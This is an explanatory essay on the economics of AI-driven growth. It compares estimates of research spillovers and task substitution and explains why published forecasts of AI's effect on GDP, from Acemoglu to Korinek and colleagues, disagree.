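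The time each round of improvement takes is a separate obstacle to explosive growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the mathematics of self-improving AI, calls this the generation time and shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. For instance, if each generation of AI took six months to build and squared the capability of the last, capability could go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in two years. Capability would then grow far faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date. Equations in which machines, ideas and output all respond continuously leave out this limit, even though training runs and chip factories take time.

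### Do ideas really become harder to find?

These thresholds all come from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which discoveries become harder as knowledge advances. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell argues that forecasts of AI's effects have relied too heavily on this theory, partly because its main proponent, Charles Jones, is also interested in AI.

The main rivals are second-wave endogenous growth models, in which a constant number of researchers can keep improving a product at a constant exponential rate. A larger population develops more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same and growth doesn't accelerate. This is another possible explanation for why growth stayed near 2 percent while the research workforce multiplied. Evidence that individual products needed ever more research doesn't rule out these models, because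 firms may switch to a new product when the old one becomes too hard to improve.

Trammell points out that almost all models in the rival theory imply that a society could produce infinite output in very little time by rapidly cutting the number of products and concentrating its researchers on the rest. This is hard to believe, since any country could have tried it already. He considers two ways to fix the theory, which have opposite consequences for automation.

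Extra researchers may barely speed up the improvement of any one product. No team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. In that case, even after full automation, the growth rate would rise only exponentially and never become infinite. If the number of robots initially grew by 15 percent a year and that rate rose by 2 percent of itself each year, the rate would take 35 years to reach 30 percent.

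The other possibility is that economic growth has been extremely inefficient, because each firm needs its own patent or trade secret and keeps reinventing what others have made. If so, automated researchers who coordinated better could cause explosive growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers generations ago and could not build anything. Trammell finds this much less plausible. He still thinks rising difficulty explains most of the fall in research productivity, so his critique makes the threshold less certain but does not offer a different one.

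### How much AI research machines can do

AI development is a natural place for research automation to begin, because much of the work is writing code and running experiments on computers. Benjamin Jones suggests measuring progress with tests such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system in 2025 completed 21 percent of them. This is above 13 percent, but it concerns only one research sector. In the simplified calculation, automating 21 percent of software research would add only about 0.3 percent to the AI workforce for each initial 1 percent increase, well short of what explosive growth requires. Replicating a paper also doesn't involve choosing what to study.

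AI systems have since become much more capable. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concluded in *Automating AI Research* (Clark 2026) that everything needed to automate the engineering parts of AI development already existed. His position gives him inside knowledge and a commercial interest, though he says he relied mainly on public information. He is less definite about original ideas, writing that if current trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace human researchers in finding new directions.

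Whether automating engineering alone is enough for explosive growth depends on σ. Suppose engineering makes up 90 percent of the tasks in software research, and people keep the 10 percent that involves choosing directions. With σ at one, automating the engineering would add 1.35 percent to the AI workforce for each initial 1 percent increase, and growth would explode. With σ at 0.5, research could become up to 225 times faster under Benjamin Jones's formula, but the choice of directions would limit any further gain. Clark's distinction between engineering and ideas is therefore crucial if tasks are weak links, but much less important otherwise.

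Observers also disagree about the current use of AI in research. Some see it as the early stage of a self-improvement loop, while others see more mundane tools in a process that people still direct, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the growth models, even mundane tools count as research capital. They bring the economy closer to the threshold if they take over new tasks quickly enough for capital's share in research to rise. If they only become faster at the same tasks and σ is below one, that share falls and the economy moves further from the threshold.

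## What the evidence says about spillovers and substitution

Whether growth fades, holds steady or explodes in these models depends mostly on the spillover exponent (φ) and the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ). Nobody can observe either directly. Most estimates of both are below 1, which suggests that growth would slow if automation stopped. But the estimates vary widely, and those of φ depend heavily on what economists count as a discovery.

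### Inferring φ from research effort

The usual method compares the growth of research effort with the growth of productivity. If φ were 1 and extra researchers were as useful as existing ones, doubling research effort would double the growth rate. If growth stays flat while effort doubles, each unit of effort must be producing half as much growth as before. The model attributes that loss to the knowledge already accumulated:

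φ = 1 − (yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of knowledge)

Research productivity here means the growth rate per unit of research effort. The exponent is the one in Charles Jones's models, where it applies to all research output.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided American investment in research and other intellectual products by the average earnings of highly educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. In their 2017 draft, this number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. With φ at 1, TFP growth should have risen 23-fold too. Instead it fell by almost half, so research productivity dropped by a factor of 41.

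That is a fall of 5.3 percent a year, while TFP, their measure of knowledge, grew by a little over 1.5 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 3.4, which implies a φ of 1 − 3.4, or −2.4. Jones and Tonetti cite the published paper for the round value of −2 that they use in their simulations.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity (percent) | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
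| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | −2.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.8 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9 or −6.2 | −6.2 or −3.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3 or −4.4 | −5.3 or −2.8 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1 or −3.3 | −5.8 or −2.7 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4 or +1.3 | −1.5 or 1.9 |
| Listed companies, by sales | Three decades | −11.1 | −0.1 |

Each crop has two values because the draft uses two methods of calculation. Only one of the 11 values of φ in the table is above 1.

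Chips have one of the highest exponents in the table because their density grew by about 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by only 7 percent. Each improvement made the next one only slightly harder, but the industry expanded its research so fast that it made many improvements, and research productivity fell quickly as a result. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

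Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, as well as in single fields such as corn and chips. The economy-wide figure matters because it includes new fields, and falling returns in old fields need not slow the economy if inventors keep opening up new ones. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a constant amount of research on new products might have remained productive while all the extra effort went into improving old ones. They consider this unlikely, since it is hard to see why a growing population would never put more people to work on new products.

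### What patents suggest instead

This method assumes that ideas and productivity grow together and doesn't measure ideas directly, so anything else that slows productivity growth looks like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore linked patents to Census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. They examined separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

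Research spending in Fort and colleagues' data tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, much as Bloom and colleagues found. But patents per dollar of research rose, and so did breakthrough patents and citations by other firms. When a firm raised its research spending by 1 percent, its patents rose by 0.26 percent at the start of the period and by 0.48 percent near the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken. After 2002, growth was lower for reasons common to all firms, regardless of how much they patented. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, though they do not test this.

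Some earlier studies found falling patents per researcher partly because of the firms they covered. Fort and colleagues also find that the simple count of patents per research dollar has declined among listed companies. But those companies' share of American patents has fallen from 63 to 55 percent, and manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents from 73 to 12 percent. Data on listed companies or manufacturers therefore miss a growing share of invention.

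Rising patents per dollar suggest that φ is above 0, but constant growth with a constant number of researchers requires a φ of at least 1. Patents per researcher would then have to grow at least as fast as the stock of knowledge. In the data Growiec and colleagues collected for their patent study, applications per researcher grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1968 to 2019, while the number of patents in force grew by 2.4 percent. If patents in force measure the stock of knowledge, φ would be 1.1 divided by 2.4, or just under 0.5. If firms also became 1 percent more willing each year to patent what they found, the true φ would be close to 0.

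Some of the disagreement about whether ideas are getting harder to find is only about what "harder" means. A chapter published by the OECD gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150, while research stayed roughly constant. Ideas were no harder to find if progress is measured in bushels, but they were harder to find if it is measured in percentage terms, because growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 percent a year. Both descriptions correspond to a φ of 0. Bloom and colleagues get a much lower value for corn because research effort, as they measure it, grew by several percent a year.

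Growth may also have slowed because new ideas displace old ones more quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ando and colleagues (2025) find research in American manufacturing has become more effective at raising productivity. They attribute the slowdown to stronger rivalry between technologies and faster obsolescence. In Growiec's terms, that would mean a higher φ and more knowledge decay (ω), which together could leave growth no faster.

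### Counting machines as research inputs

Growiec and his co-authors conclude from their patent study that researchers need more and better equipment to find ideas, and that ideas are not simply getting harder to find. They estimate the productivity of researchers and of research capital separately, then combine the two into an overall measure of research productivity. From 1968 to 2019, this measure fell, rose and fell again around a constant average, without the collapse that Bloom and colleagues report.

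Much of the difference comes from how the two studies measure discoveries. Growiec and colleagues count new patents, while Bloom and colleagues use the percentage growth of productivity. When Growiec and colleagues use productivity growth instead, they find that researchers become 2.5 percent less productive each year and that research capital also becomes less productive.

Adding machines to the calculation does not by itself make research look more productive. Research capital grew by 3.4 percent a year and the number of researchers by 2.1 percent, so total inputs grew faster than the number of researchers. If we give capital a weight of one third, as in Growiec and colleagues' main estimates, and combine the inputs in the simplest way, the patent figures give a φ of about 0.3 instead of just under 0.5.

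The finding that equipment is scarce is based on its falling productivity. In the preferred estimates, the productivity of each unit of capital fell by an average of 1.3 to 1.6 percent a year, with large swings. Growiec and colleagues emphasise the swings and hope that artificial intelligence will bring the next upswing. But if the same amount of equipment now yields fewer patents, that could be a sign that discoveries are getting harder.

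Research capital fell behind in these data largely because the number of researchers kept growing. The shortage therefore does not clearly support a φ above 1, the case in Growiec's model where laboratory machines eventually limit discovery. If the number of researchers had stayed constant, their effective work would have grown only as fast as their productivity, at 1.1 percent a year, compared with roughly 2 percent for effective research capital. Capital would also have grown more slowly in such an economy, so the comparison is rough. It still fits a φ below 1 better, because human thought would have become the scarcer input once the research workforce stopped growing.

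### Why φ is hard to separate from the inputs

Any mistake in measuring research effort changes the estimate of φ. If the people who enter research as it expands are less suited to it, the number of researchers grows faster than effective research effort. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), as Fort and colleagues explain, show that this can temporarily lower average research productivity. The decline should end when the share of people in research stops rising, whereas a low φ would keep slowing growth.

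Duplicated work has the same effect on the data. So would a growing number of poorly paid academic researchers who contribute little. The blog Nintil raises this possibility but rejects it for chips, where the count covers only the semiconductor industry. Measuring effort by spending can also bias φ in the other direction. Computers have become much cheaper relative to graduates' wages, so converting a research budget into an equivalent number of researchers greatly understates how much computing it buys.

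The next table recalculates φ for the American economy on the assumption that only part of the measured growth in research effort was effective.

| Part of the growth in research effort that was effective | Implied φ |
|---|---|
| All | −2.4 |
| Half | −1.0 |
| A quarter | −0.3 |
| None | 0.4 |

Even in the last row, φ is below 1 because TFP growth slowed. φ could equal 1 only if the extra research contributed nothing and the slowdown had causes unrelated to discovery. That combination is hard to believe, so the evidence supports a φ below 1 much better than it supports any particular value.

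The value of φ still matters for forecasts. An economy with a φ of −2.4 and fully effective research has the same past growth as one with a φ of −1 and half of the extra effort wasted. But if AI raised the growth of knowledge from 2 to 20 percent a year in both, and research inputs then stayed constant, growth would return to 2 percent after about 13 years in the first economy and 22 or 23 years in the second.

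### What estimates of capital and labour reveal about σ

Economists have studied substitution for longer than spillovers, but usually between capital and labour rather than between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite three sources for their σ of 0.3. Gechert et al. (2022) review many earlier estimates and argue for an average of 0.3, Oberfield and Raval (2021) find values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young (2025) finds about 0.4 to 0.5.

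These estimates are upper limits on σ across tasks. When wages rise and machine prices do not, firms rely more heavily on the tasks machines already do, and σ measures how easily they can do that. Firms also give machines new tasks. The measured elasticity between capital and labour combines both responses, so it is higher than σ.

An upper limit on σ supports the claim that tasks are weak links, but does not show how weak they are. If the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.6, σ could be 0.5 or 0.1. The assumed σ of 0.3 equals the average elasticity between capital and labour in the review, so the two are consistent only if wages have little influence on which tasks firms automate.

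Small differences in σ can have large effects. Unlimited cognitive labour gives a one-off gain that raises output by 19 percent when σ is 0.3, but increases it 2.6-fold when σ is 0.7, the top of Oberfield and Raval's range.

The estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, and they count trucks and warehouses as capital along with computers, so they are a poor guide to how easily producers could work around the last human tasks if programs became a thousand times cheaper. Research may also differ from other work. Growiec and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital and researchers, which is higher than all three economy-wide figures, though it too is only an upper limit for individual research tasks.

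More specific evidence for a σ below 1 comes from Young's study, and Jones and Tonetti confirm the result with different data. By the standard accounting, labour in American private business has become 2.3 percent more productive a year since 1950, while capital has become 1.0 percent less productive a year, although machines have improved. Automation can explain capital's decline because it spreads a given amount of capital over more tasks, which lowers capital's measured productivity only if σ is below 1. The calculation of the decline does not depend much on σ. The result fits a σ below 1 well but does not prove it, because a general drag on productivity could also have contributed. The falling share of income paid to computers is also evidence for a σ below 1.

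### More research input or a higher exponent

These estimates describe research done mainly by people. AI could add to the research input, as hiring more scientists would, or it could raise φ itself, so that past discoveries help more with the next ones. The effects of these two changes on growth look very different. The table starts from 2 percent growth in knowledge, a φ of −2 and a constant number of researchers.

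| Years from now | No change | Ten times the research input | φ rises from −2 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

More research input causes a sudden jump that fades. A higher exponent φ causes only a slower decline, with no jump, and knowledge takes about 195 years to reach the level it would have reached with ten times the input. A burst of discoveries after a new AI system appears is therefore evidence of more research input. Evidence of a higher φ would have to come from research that stays productive for many years as knowledge accumulates.

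Growiec expects digital technology to raise φ by making existing knowledge easier to find and combine. Mi and colleagues model a version of this idea in which AI can also do harm. In their model, AI condenses the stock of knowledge into an amount that people can use to come up with new ideas. Research is most productive at an intermediate amount of condensed knowledge, because researchers lack material to combine when there is too little and struggle to absorb it when there is too much.

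Better AI relieves overloaded researchers, but may also discard information that would have been valuable later. Mi and colleagues find a middle range, the "AI trap", in which faster AI progress makes each researcher less productive because the lost information outweighs the relief. Growth still rises in the long run because society puts more people into research. In their model, growth can continue at a constant rate with a constant population, as long as AI's ability to condense knowledge improves as fast as knowledge accumulates. The model assumes that AI keeps improving at a steady pace. φ is not fixed in the model, because more knowledge can help or hinder researchers depending on how much they already have to absorb.

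Whether AI widens the search for ideas also depends on what firms gain from searching. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) treats discovery as combining existing ideas. Combinations of distant ideas fail more often but bring larger advances. AI makes them easier to find, which at first encourages firms to be more ambitious. But rivals have AI too, so a successful product loses its lead sooner. Under some conditions, once AI does enough of the research, firms return to small improvements. The growth of knowledge may still speed up, because small improvements come more often, or it may slow down.

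The data so far are mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and co-authors (2026) of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by almost 5 percent. They also cite a study by Hill and Stein (2026), which found that AlphaFold2, the protein structure system, instead broadened research by increasing work on proteins whose structures had been unknown, compared with those already mapped. Neither study shows whether φ has changed, because counts of papers and topics do not measure how much past work contributed to new discoveries.

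AI could also weaken the transfer of knowledge between people. Much professional skill is tacit, learned by working beside someone who has it rather than from books. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models economies that grow because the best experts each train several novices, who later train others. When machines take over entry-level work, output rises at once. But the best experts then need fewer novices, so some novices go to weaker mentors, learn less and later become weaker mentors themselves. Growth can therefore fall even if no junior jobs disappear.

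Novices would pay for a place with a top expert, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against skills they have yet to learn. They can offer only their labour, and automation can make it harder for them to get a place by making that labour less valuable. The effect reverses if AI saves experts so much supervision time that they expand and train more novices in total. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better. Several studies find weaker employment among junior workers in occupations more exposed to AI, but none yet tracks whom those workers learn from.

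Spillovers between tasks could erode the human bottleneck. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines improve with data from the work they do, and data from one task can help with similar ones. If chains of similar tasks connect the whole economy, machines eventually take over almost everything, whatever the value of σ. Without those chains, full automation depends on how σ compares with the speed at which extra data stops helping. It is more likely when σ is low, because scarce tasks then attract more resources and so generate the data that machines need to learn them. So although a low σ makes human tasks a tighter limit on output, people may still lose those tasks. If the stock of machines is constant, the human share of tasks shrinks ever more slowly, so the last human tasks may take very long to disappear.

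### A famous proof and the wider economy

A recent proof in mathematics is a striking example of faster discovery. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI system, Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

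The proof shows that AI can add research input of very high quality, but it is compatible with almost any value of φ. Even if past theorems made new ones much harder to find, a large enough increase in input could still have produced the proof. Estimating φ for mathematics would require knowing whether the same AI system, with the same computing power, now proves new theorems faster because it can build on this one. The proof does have immediate spillovers, because many results that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that assumption, but mathematicians had already done the work of deriving them.

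A high φ in mathematics would not establish a high φ for the economy. Research in other fields can require clinical trials, growing seasons or particle accelerators, whereas a computer can check a proof within days. The density of computer chips, with a φ of about 0.8, grew by 35 percent a year for more than four decades, while the productivity of the American economy grew by less than 2 percent a year.

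## How the cases compare, and why published forecasts disagree

Most estimates of φ are below 1, and in Growiec's model such values mean slower growth than in the industrial era. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2 and still find that growth accelerates, because machines in their model never stop taking over human tasks. So φ alone doesn't determine whether growth is faster or slower than in the industrial era. The next table shows growth per person in the eight cases, in percent a year.

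| Case | What people keep | φ | Machines in research | Population | Long-run growth | Next 50 years | Against 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States since 1950 | 67% of tasks in 1950, 19% in 2023 | About −2 | Yes | Growing | Perhaps 0.3 from lasting sources | Steady at about 2 since 1950 | The benchmark |
| Strong spillovers | A fixed set of cognitive tasks | 1 or more | Yes | Constant | 1.2 to 12.9 in the examples | Moves to its new rate within decades | Faster or slower |
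| Weak spillovers, lasting knowledge | The same | Below 1 | Yes | Constant | 0 | Falls to 1.3 (φ = 0.5) or 0.5 (φ = −2) | Slower |
| Weak spillovers, 0.5% decay | The same | Below 1 | Yes | Constant | 0, at a fixed level of output | Falls to 1.2 or 0.3 | Slower |
| Spillovers to research machines | The same | Above 1, and machines improve too | Yes | Constant | 15 | Rises to 3.0 | Faster |
| Advancing automation | A share that shrinks towards zero | −2 | Yes | Grows 1% a year | 19 | Rises to about 2.5 | Faster |
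| Permanent human tasks | 3% of tasks | −2 | Yes | Grows 1% a year | 0.2 | Rises to about 2.5, or surges above 10 in Davidson's model | Faster, then slower |
| Research automated first | 65% of production | 0.5 | Fully automated | Constant | Explosive | Rises to 2.9 | Faster |

These rates are worked examples rather than forecasts. The two weak-spillover rows assume that human thought already limits research, and the last row assumes that σ equals 1.

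After 50 years, growth is between 2.5 and 3 percent in all the fast cases, even though their long-run rates are 15 percent, 19 percent and infinity. In the slow cases, growth starts to fall immediately, so by then it is at least as far from the benchmark as in the fast cases. Growth becomes very fast within a few decades only if machines' abilities jump suddenly, as in Davidson's simulations, or if all machines improve as quickly as computers have.

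### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change | Starting case | Long-run growth before | After | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People permanently keep 3% of tasks | Advancing automation | 19 | 0.2 | Faster becomes slower |
| Only people do research | Advancing automation | 19 | 1.0 | Faster becomes slower |
| Population stops growing | Advancing automation | 19 | 0 | Faster becomes slower, after centuries |
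| σ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | Advancing automation | 19 | Explosive | Faster either way |
| Population grows 1% a year | Weak spillovers, φ = 0.5 | 0 | 2 | Slower becomes equal |
| Spillovers also reach research machines | Strong spillovers | 2 | 15 | Equal becomes faster |
| σ falls below 1 | Half of research automated, φ = 0.5 | Explosive | 0 | Faster becomes slower |

Forecast growth depends most on whether the human share of tasks keeps shrinking. Jones and Tonetti's growth rate of 19 percent comes close to the tenfold acceleration that *The Economics of p(doom)* associates only with full automation, because in their model the human share never stops shrinking.

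Growth can depend on which tasks people keep, as well as how many. In an extension of Ide's model, automating only routine work, which teaches novices little, raises output without harming the transfer of skill. It can also raise long-run growth if it frees experts to supervise more people. Growth falls once machines take over the tasks that teach novices the trade, unless experts supervise enough additional people to make up for the loss. Automation could therefore speed up growth at first and slow it later.

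Removing machines from research lowers growth nearly as much as freezing the list of tasks. If only people did research and their number grew by 1 percent a year, ideas would grow by a third of a percent a year with φ at −2. In the private-business calibration, a 1 percent increase in ideas eventually raises income by 2.86 percent, so income would grow by just under 1 percent a year, half the industrial-era rate, even if automation continued forever.

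With a constant population and advancing automation, growth would slow so gradually that, once the temporary drag on productivity had ended, its rate would take at least 700 years to halve. A forecaster looking 50 years ahead could ignore this slowdown.

For σ, Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb that links total returns to quantities economists can measure:

Total returns ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

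With human improvement of 0.5 percent a year, an automation rate of 1.7 percent and output growth of 3 percent, a σ of 0.3 gives almost exactly one and a σ of 0.5 gives 1.3. Growth becomes explosive at a σ of about 0.32. As long as automation continues, long-run growth is at least 2 percent at all of these values. A low σ reverses the comparison only when the set of automated tasks is fixed.

### Two estimates from one formula

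Forecasts for the next decade depend on few of these assumptions. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to TFP over ten years, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel responded with an estimate ten times as high. Both estimates are the product of the same four inputs, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares. The last column below shows the result of changing one input at a time in Acemoglu's calculation.

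| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI (share of GDP) | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

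The two estimates differ mostly because they assume different values for how much work AI can do and how much of it firms will find worth automating. The formula is based on Hulten's theorem: a small cost saving on a task raises aggregate productivity in proportion to what the economy spends on that task. When savings are small, σ does not affect the result, and φ does not appear because the formula leaves out research. Each estimate is a one-off gain in the level of productivity and does not cover growth after the decade ends.

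Acemoglu estimates a TFP gain of 0.07 percentage points a year, and Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.68. Output per person rises by more than TFP because firms respond by installing more machines. Dividing the TFP gains by a labour share of 60 percent gives rough additions to growth in output per person of 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points a year.

### Forecasts from 2026

Korinek and colleagues start from similar inputs but add a σ of 0.5, investment that responds to higher returns, and a small effect on research. In their three scenarios for 2030, AI performs 4, 12 or 30 percent of the economy's work, and total output grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent that year, compared with 2 percent without AI. Growth rises quickly to reach those rates, so the annual average over the six years from 2024 is lower, at 2.3, 3.3 and 6.7 percent.

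Faster discovery contributes almost nothing to the extreme scenario. If ideas are about as hard to find as in Jones and Tonetti's model, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues leave out some feedback between research and automation, so they consider this estimate a lower bound. Most of the boom comes from cheaper cognitive work and from a stock of machines 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. If the supply of machines responded a third as strongly to higher returns, output in 2030 would be 21 percent above its path without AI instead of 32 percent.

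Aghion and Bunel also assume that AI does 30 percent of the work, as in the extreme scenario. Their estimate is much lower because the savings per task are about half as large and arrive over ten years instead of six, and because the formula they use includes no resulting investment boom.

Surveys that ask directly about growth give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports on a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predicted 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

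In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues instead asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do certain tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Put through the model, the answers imply median growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. The surveys took place at least five months apart, so opinions may have changed. Respondents' views about AI can also imply much faster growth in a particular model than they would predict if asked about the economy.

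Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they do not offer it as a forecast. They suggest thinking first about income levels. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while a tenfold increase takes 16.6 percent. AI insiders often predict growth in that higher range. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 percent.

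Double-digit growth, in their view, requires five things together:

- machines take over work quickly across the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on what machines produce
- buyers exist for the extra output and firms invest to make it
- cyber incidents do not destroy much of the gain
- AI automates research and technology advances explosively

The first, second and fifth conditions correspond respectively to the speed of automation, σ and the automation of research. The growth models mostly omit the third and fourth. The fifth seems unnecessary for a short boom, since growth passes 15 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario even though research contributes very little. It matters more for whether fast growth lasts.

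In his 2026 essay, Charles Jones says growth could accelerate once machines have taken over most of the weak links, but he gives no date. He also says weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers sooner, because damage to one link, such as the financial system, can seriously harm everything that depends on it.

| Forecast or scenario | Published figure | Horizon | Added growth (points a year) | Main assumption |
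|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP 0.66% higher | Ten years | 0.1 | Profitable on 4.6% of work |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP 6.8% higher | Ten years | 1.1 | Profitable on 30% of work |
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | GDP growth of 2.5% | Medium run | 0.5 | Respondents' own judgement |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | GDP growth of 2.4% | 2030 | 0.4 | AI does 4% of work |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | GDP growth of 5.4% | 2030 | 3.4 | AI does 12% of work |
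| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | GDP growth of 15.4% | 2030 | 13.4 | AI does 30% of work |
| Moll and Imas | GDP growth of 4 to 5% | 10 to 15 years | 2 to 3 | Some work and goods resist automation |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 2.5% per person | 2075 | 0.5 | Machines improve as they have since 1950 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 9.6% per person | 2040 | 7.6 | All machines improve as computers have |

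Added growth is relative to each source's own baseline, or to 2 percent where the source gives none. Most of the forecasts cover 15 years or less, which is too short to distinguish the fast cases in the first table. A person could accept Acemoglu's figure for this decade and still expect explosive growth in the next century.

### The dispute over bottlenecks

Coey's blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticizes the slowest of these results, from the January draft by Jones and Tonetti, in which output by 2040 is only 4 percent higher than it would be without an acceleration. Coey accepts the model as a way to account for past growth but sees little in it that is specific to AI.

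One of Coey's objections is that AI may change φ itself by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. In the private-business calibration, raising φ from −2 to just −1.85 pushes total returns past one, which makes growth explosive in the long run. But even with φ at −1, the growth rate of ideas would rise only from 1 to 1.01 percent in the first year. Coey is probably right that the model's long-run results are fragile, but a higher φ would not make growth fast over the next few decades.

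He also argues that firms will aim research at the tasks that hold production back, whereas in the model a new idea improves machines equally at all tasks. But firms have always had a reason to do this, so the automation rate measured since 1950 already includes the results. The objection matters if AI makes bottlenecks easier to address than before.

Coey proposes adding "digital workers" as a third input, next to people and machines. People and machines already substitute perfectly within a task, and Jones and Tonetti point out that a new way of performing a task is equivalent to a rise in the productivity of an existing input, so a digital worker is equivalent to a better machine. It speeds up growth only if it improves faster than other machines or can do tasks that they cannot.

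His suggestion that people and AI often do a task jointly could matter more. Suppose people permanently keep some tasks, but new ideas make them better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that 1 percent more ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive. If it made them 2 percent more productive, long-run growth would be 2 percent a year instead of 0.2, and the permanent human tasks would no longer cause a slowdown. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5 percent by introspection, so this part of the model has little evidence to support it.

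Other critics mainly dispute how fast automation will happen. They expect general-purpose robots by about 2030, after which people would no longer be the bottleneck and σ between human and machine tasks would hardly matter. In reply, Jones and Tonetti point mainly to the historical record, in which machines took over the remaining tasks at a fairly stable rate for seven decades, even as computers and the internet spread. They also think people will keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia at night or negotiating a delicate business deal.

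The critics' timetable would break sharply with that record. For the human share of tasks to fall from 19 to 3 percent in 15 years, machines would have to take over about 12 percent of the remaining tasks every year. That is seven times the rate in private business since 1950 and three times the rate in the computer industry. It is also much faster than either of the two calibrations that Jones and Tonetti call extremes.

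If automation did go that fast, bottlenecks would not prevent a boom. The formula for steady automation gives growth of 2.4 percent at the historical rate of automation. At the faster rate, it gives about 18 percent with a σ of 0.3 and 15 percent with a σ of 0.2, provided that society could build machines quickly enough. The two sides therefore disagree far more about the speed of automation than about the strength of bottlenecks.

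*Data-Driven Automation* gives a reason to expect slow progress. In its simulations, the automated share rises roughly with the logarithm of time, so it increases about as much between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10. When data from one task becomes more useful for others, the automated share jumps once but does not keep rising faster afterwards. The simulations may fit a period when supply problems prevent a rapid expansion of computing. Current investment in data centres and chips is instead expanding computing, as Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) document in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*.

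### What data could settle

Direct measurement could settle the dispute about the speed of automation fairly soon. If machines take on 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the human share of tasks will fall from 19 to about 10 percent in five years. At the historical rate, it will still be above 17 percent. Even a rough survey of tasks, repeated with the same method, would detect that difference.

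Better measurement of the past could also change the long-run result. If machines have taken over tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT reported, the rule of thumb gives total returns of 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3 percent, below the industrial-era benchmark. But if automation was slower, human improvement could explain more of past growth. With people improving by 1.1 percent a year, the highest rate consistent with the accounts in that case, long-run growth would be about 3.4 percent.

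Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find only small effects of AI on aggregate productivity. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes older than generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Small effects so far are consistent with all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which start from the same low level of AI use in mid-2026 and barely diverge until after 2027.

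Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would lose in the extreme scenario. If they won, that scenario would not have happened on schedule, but growth could still have reached 10 percent, and explosive growth could still come later.

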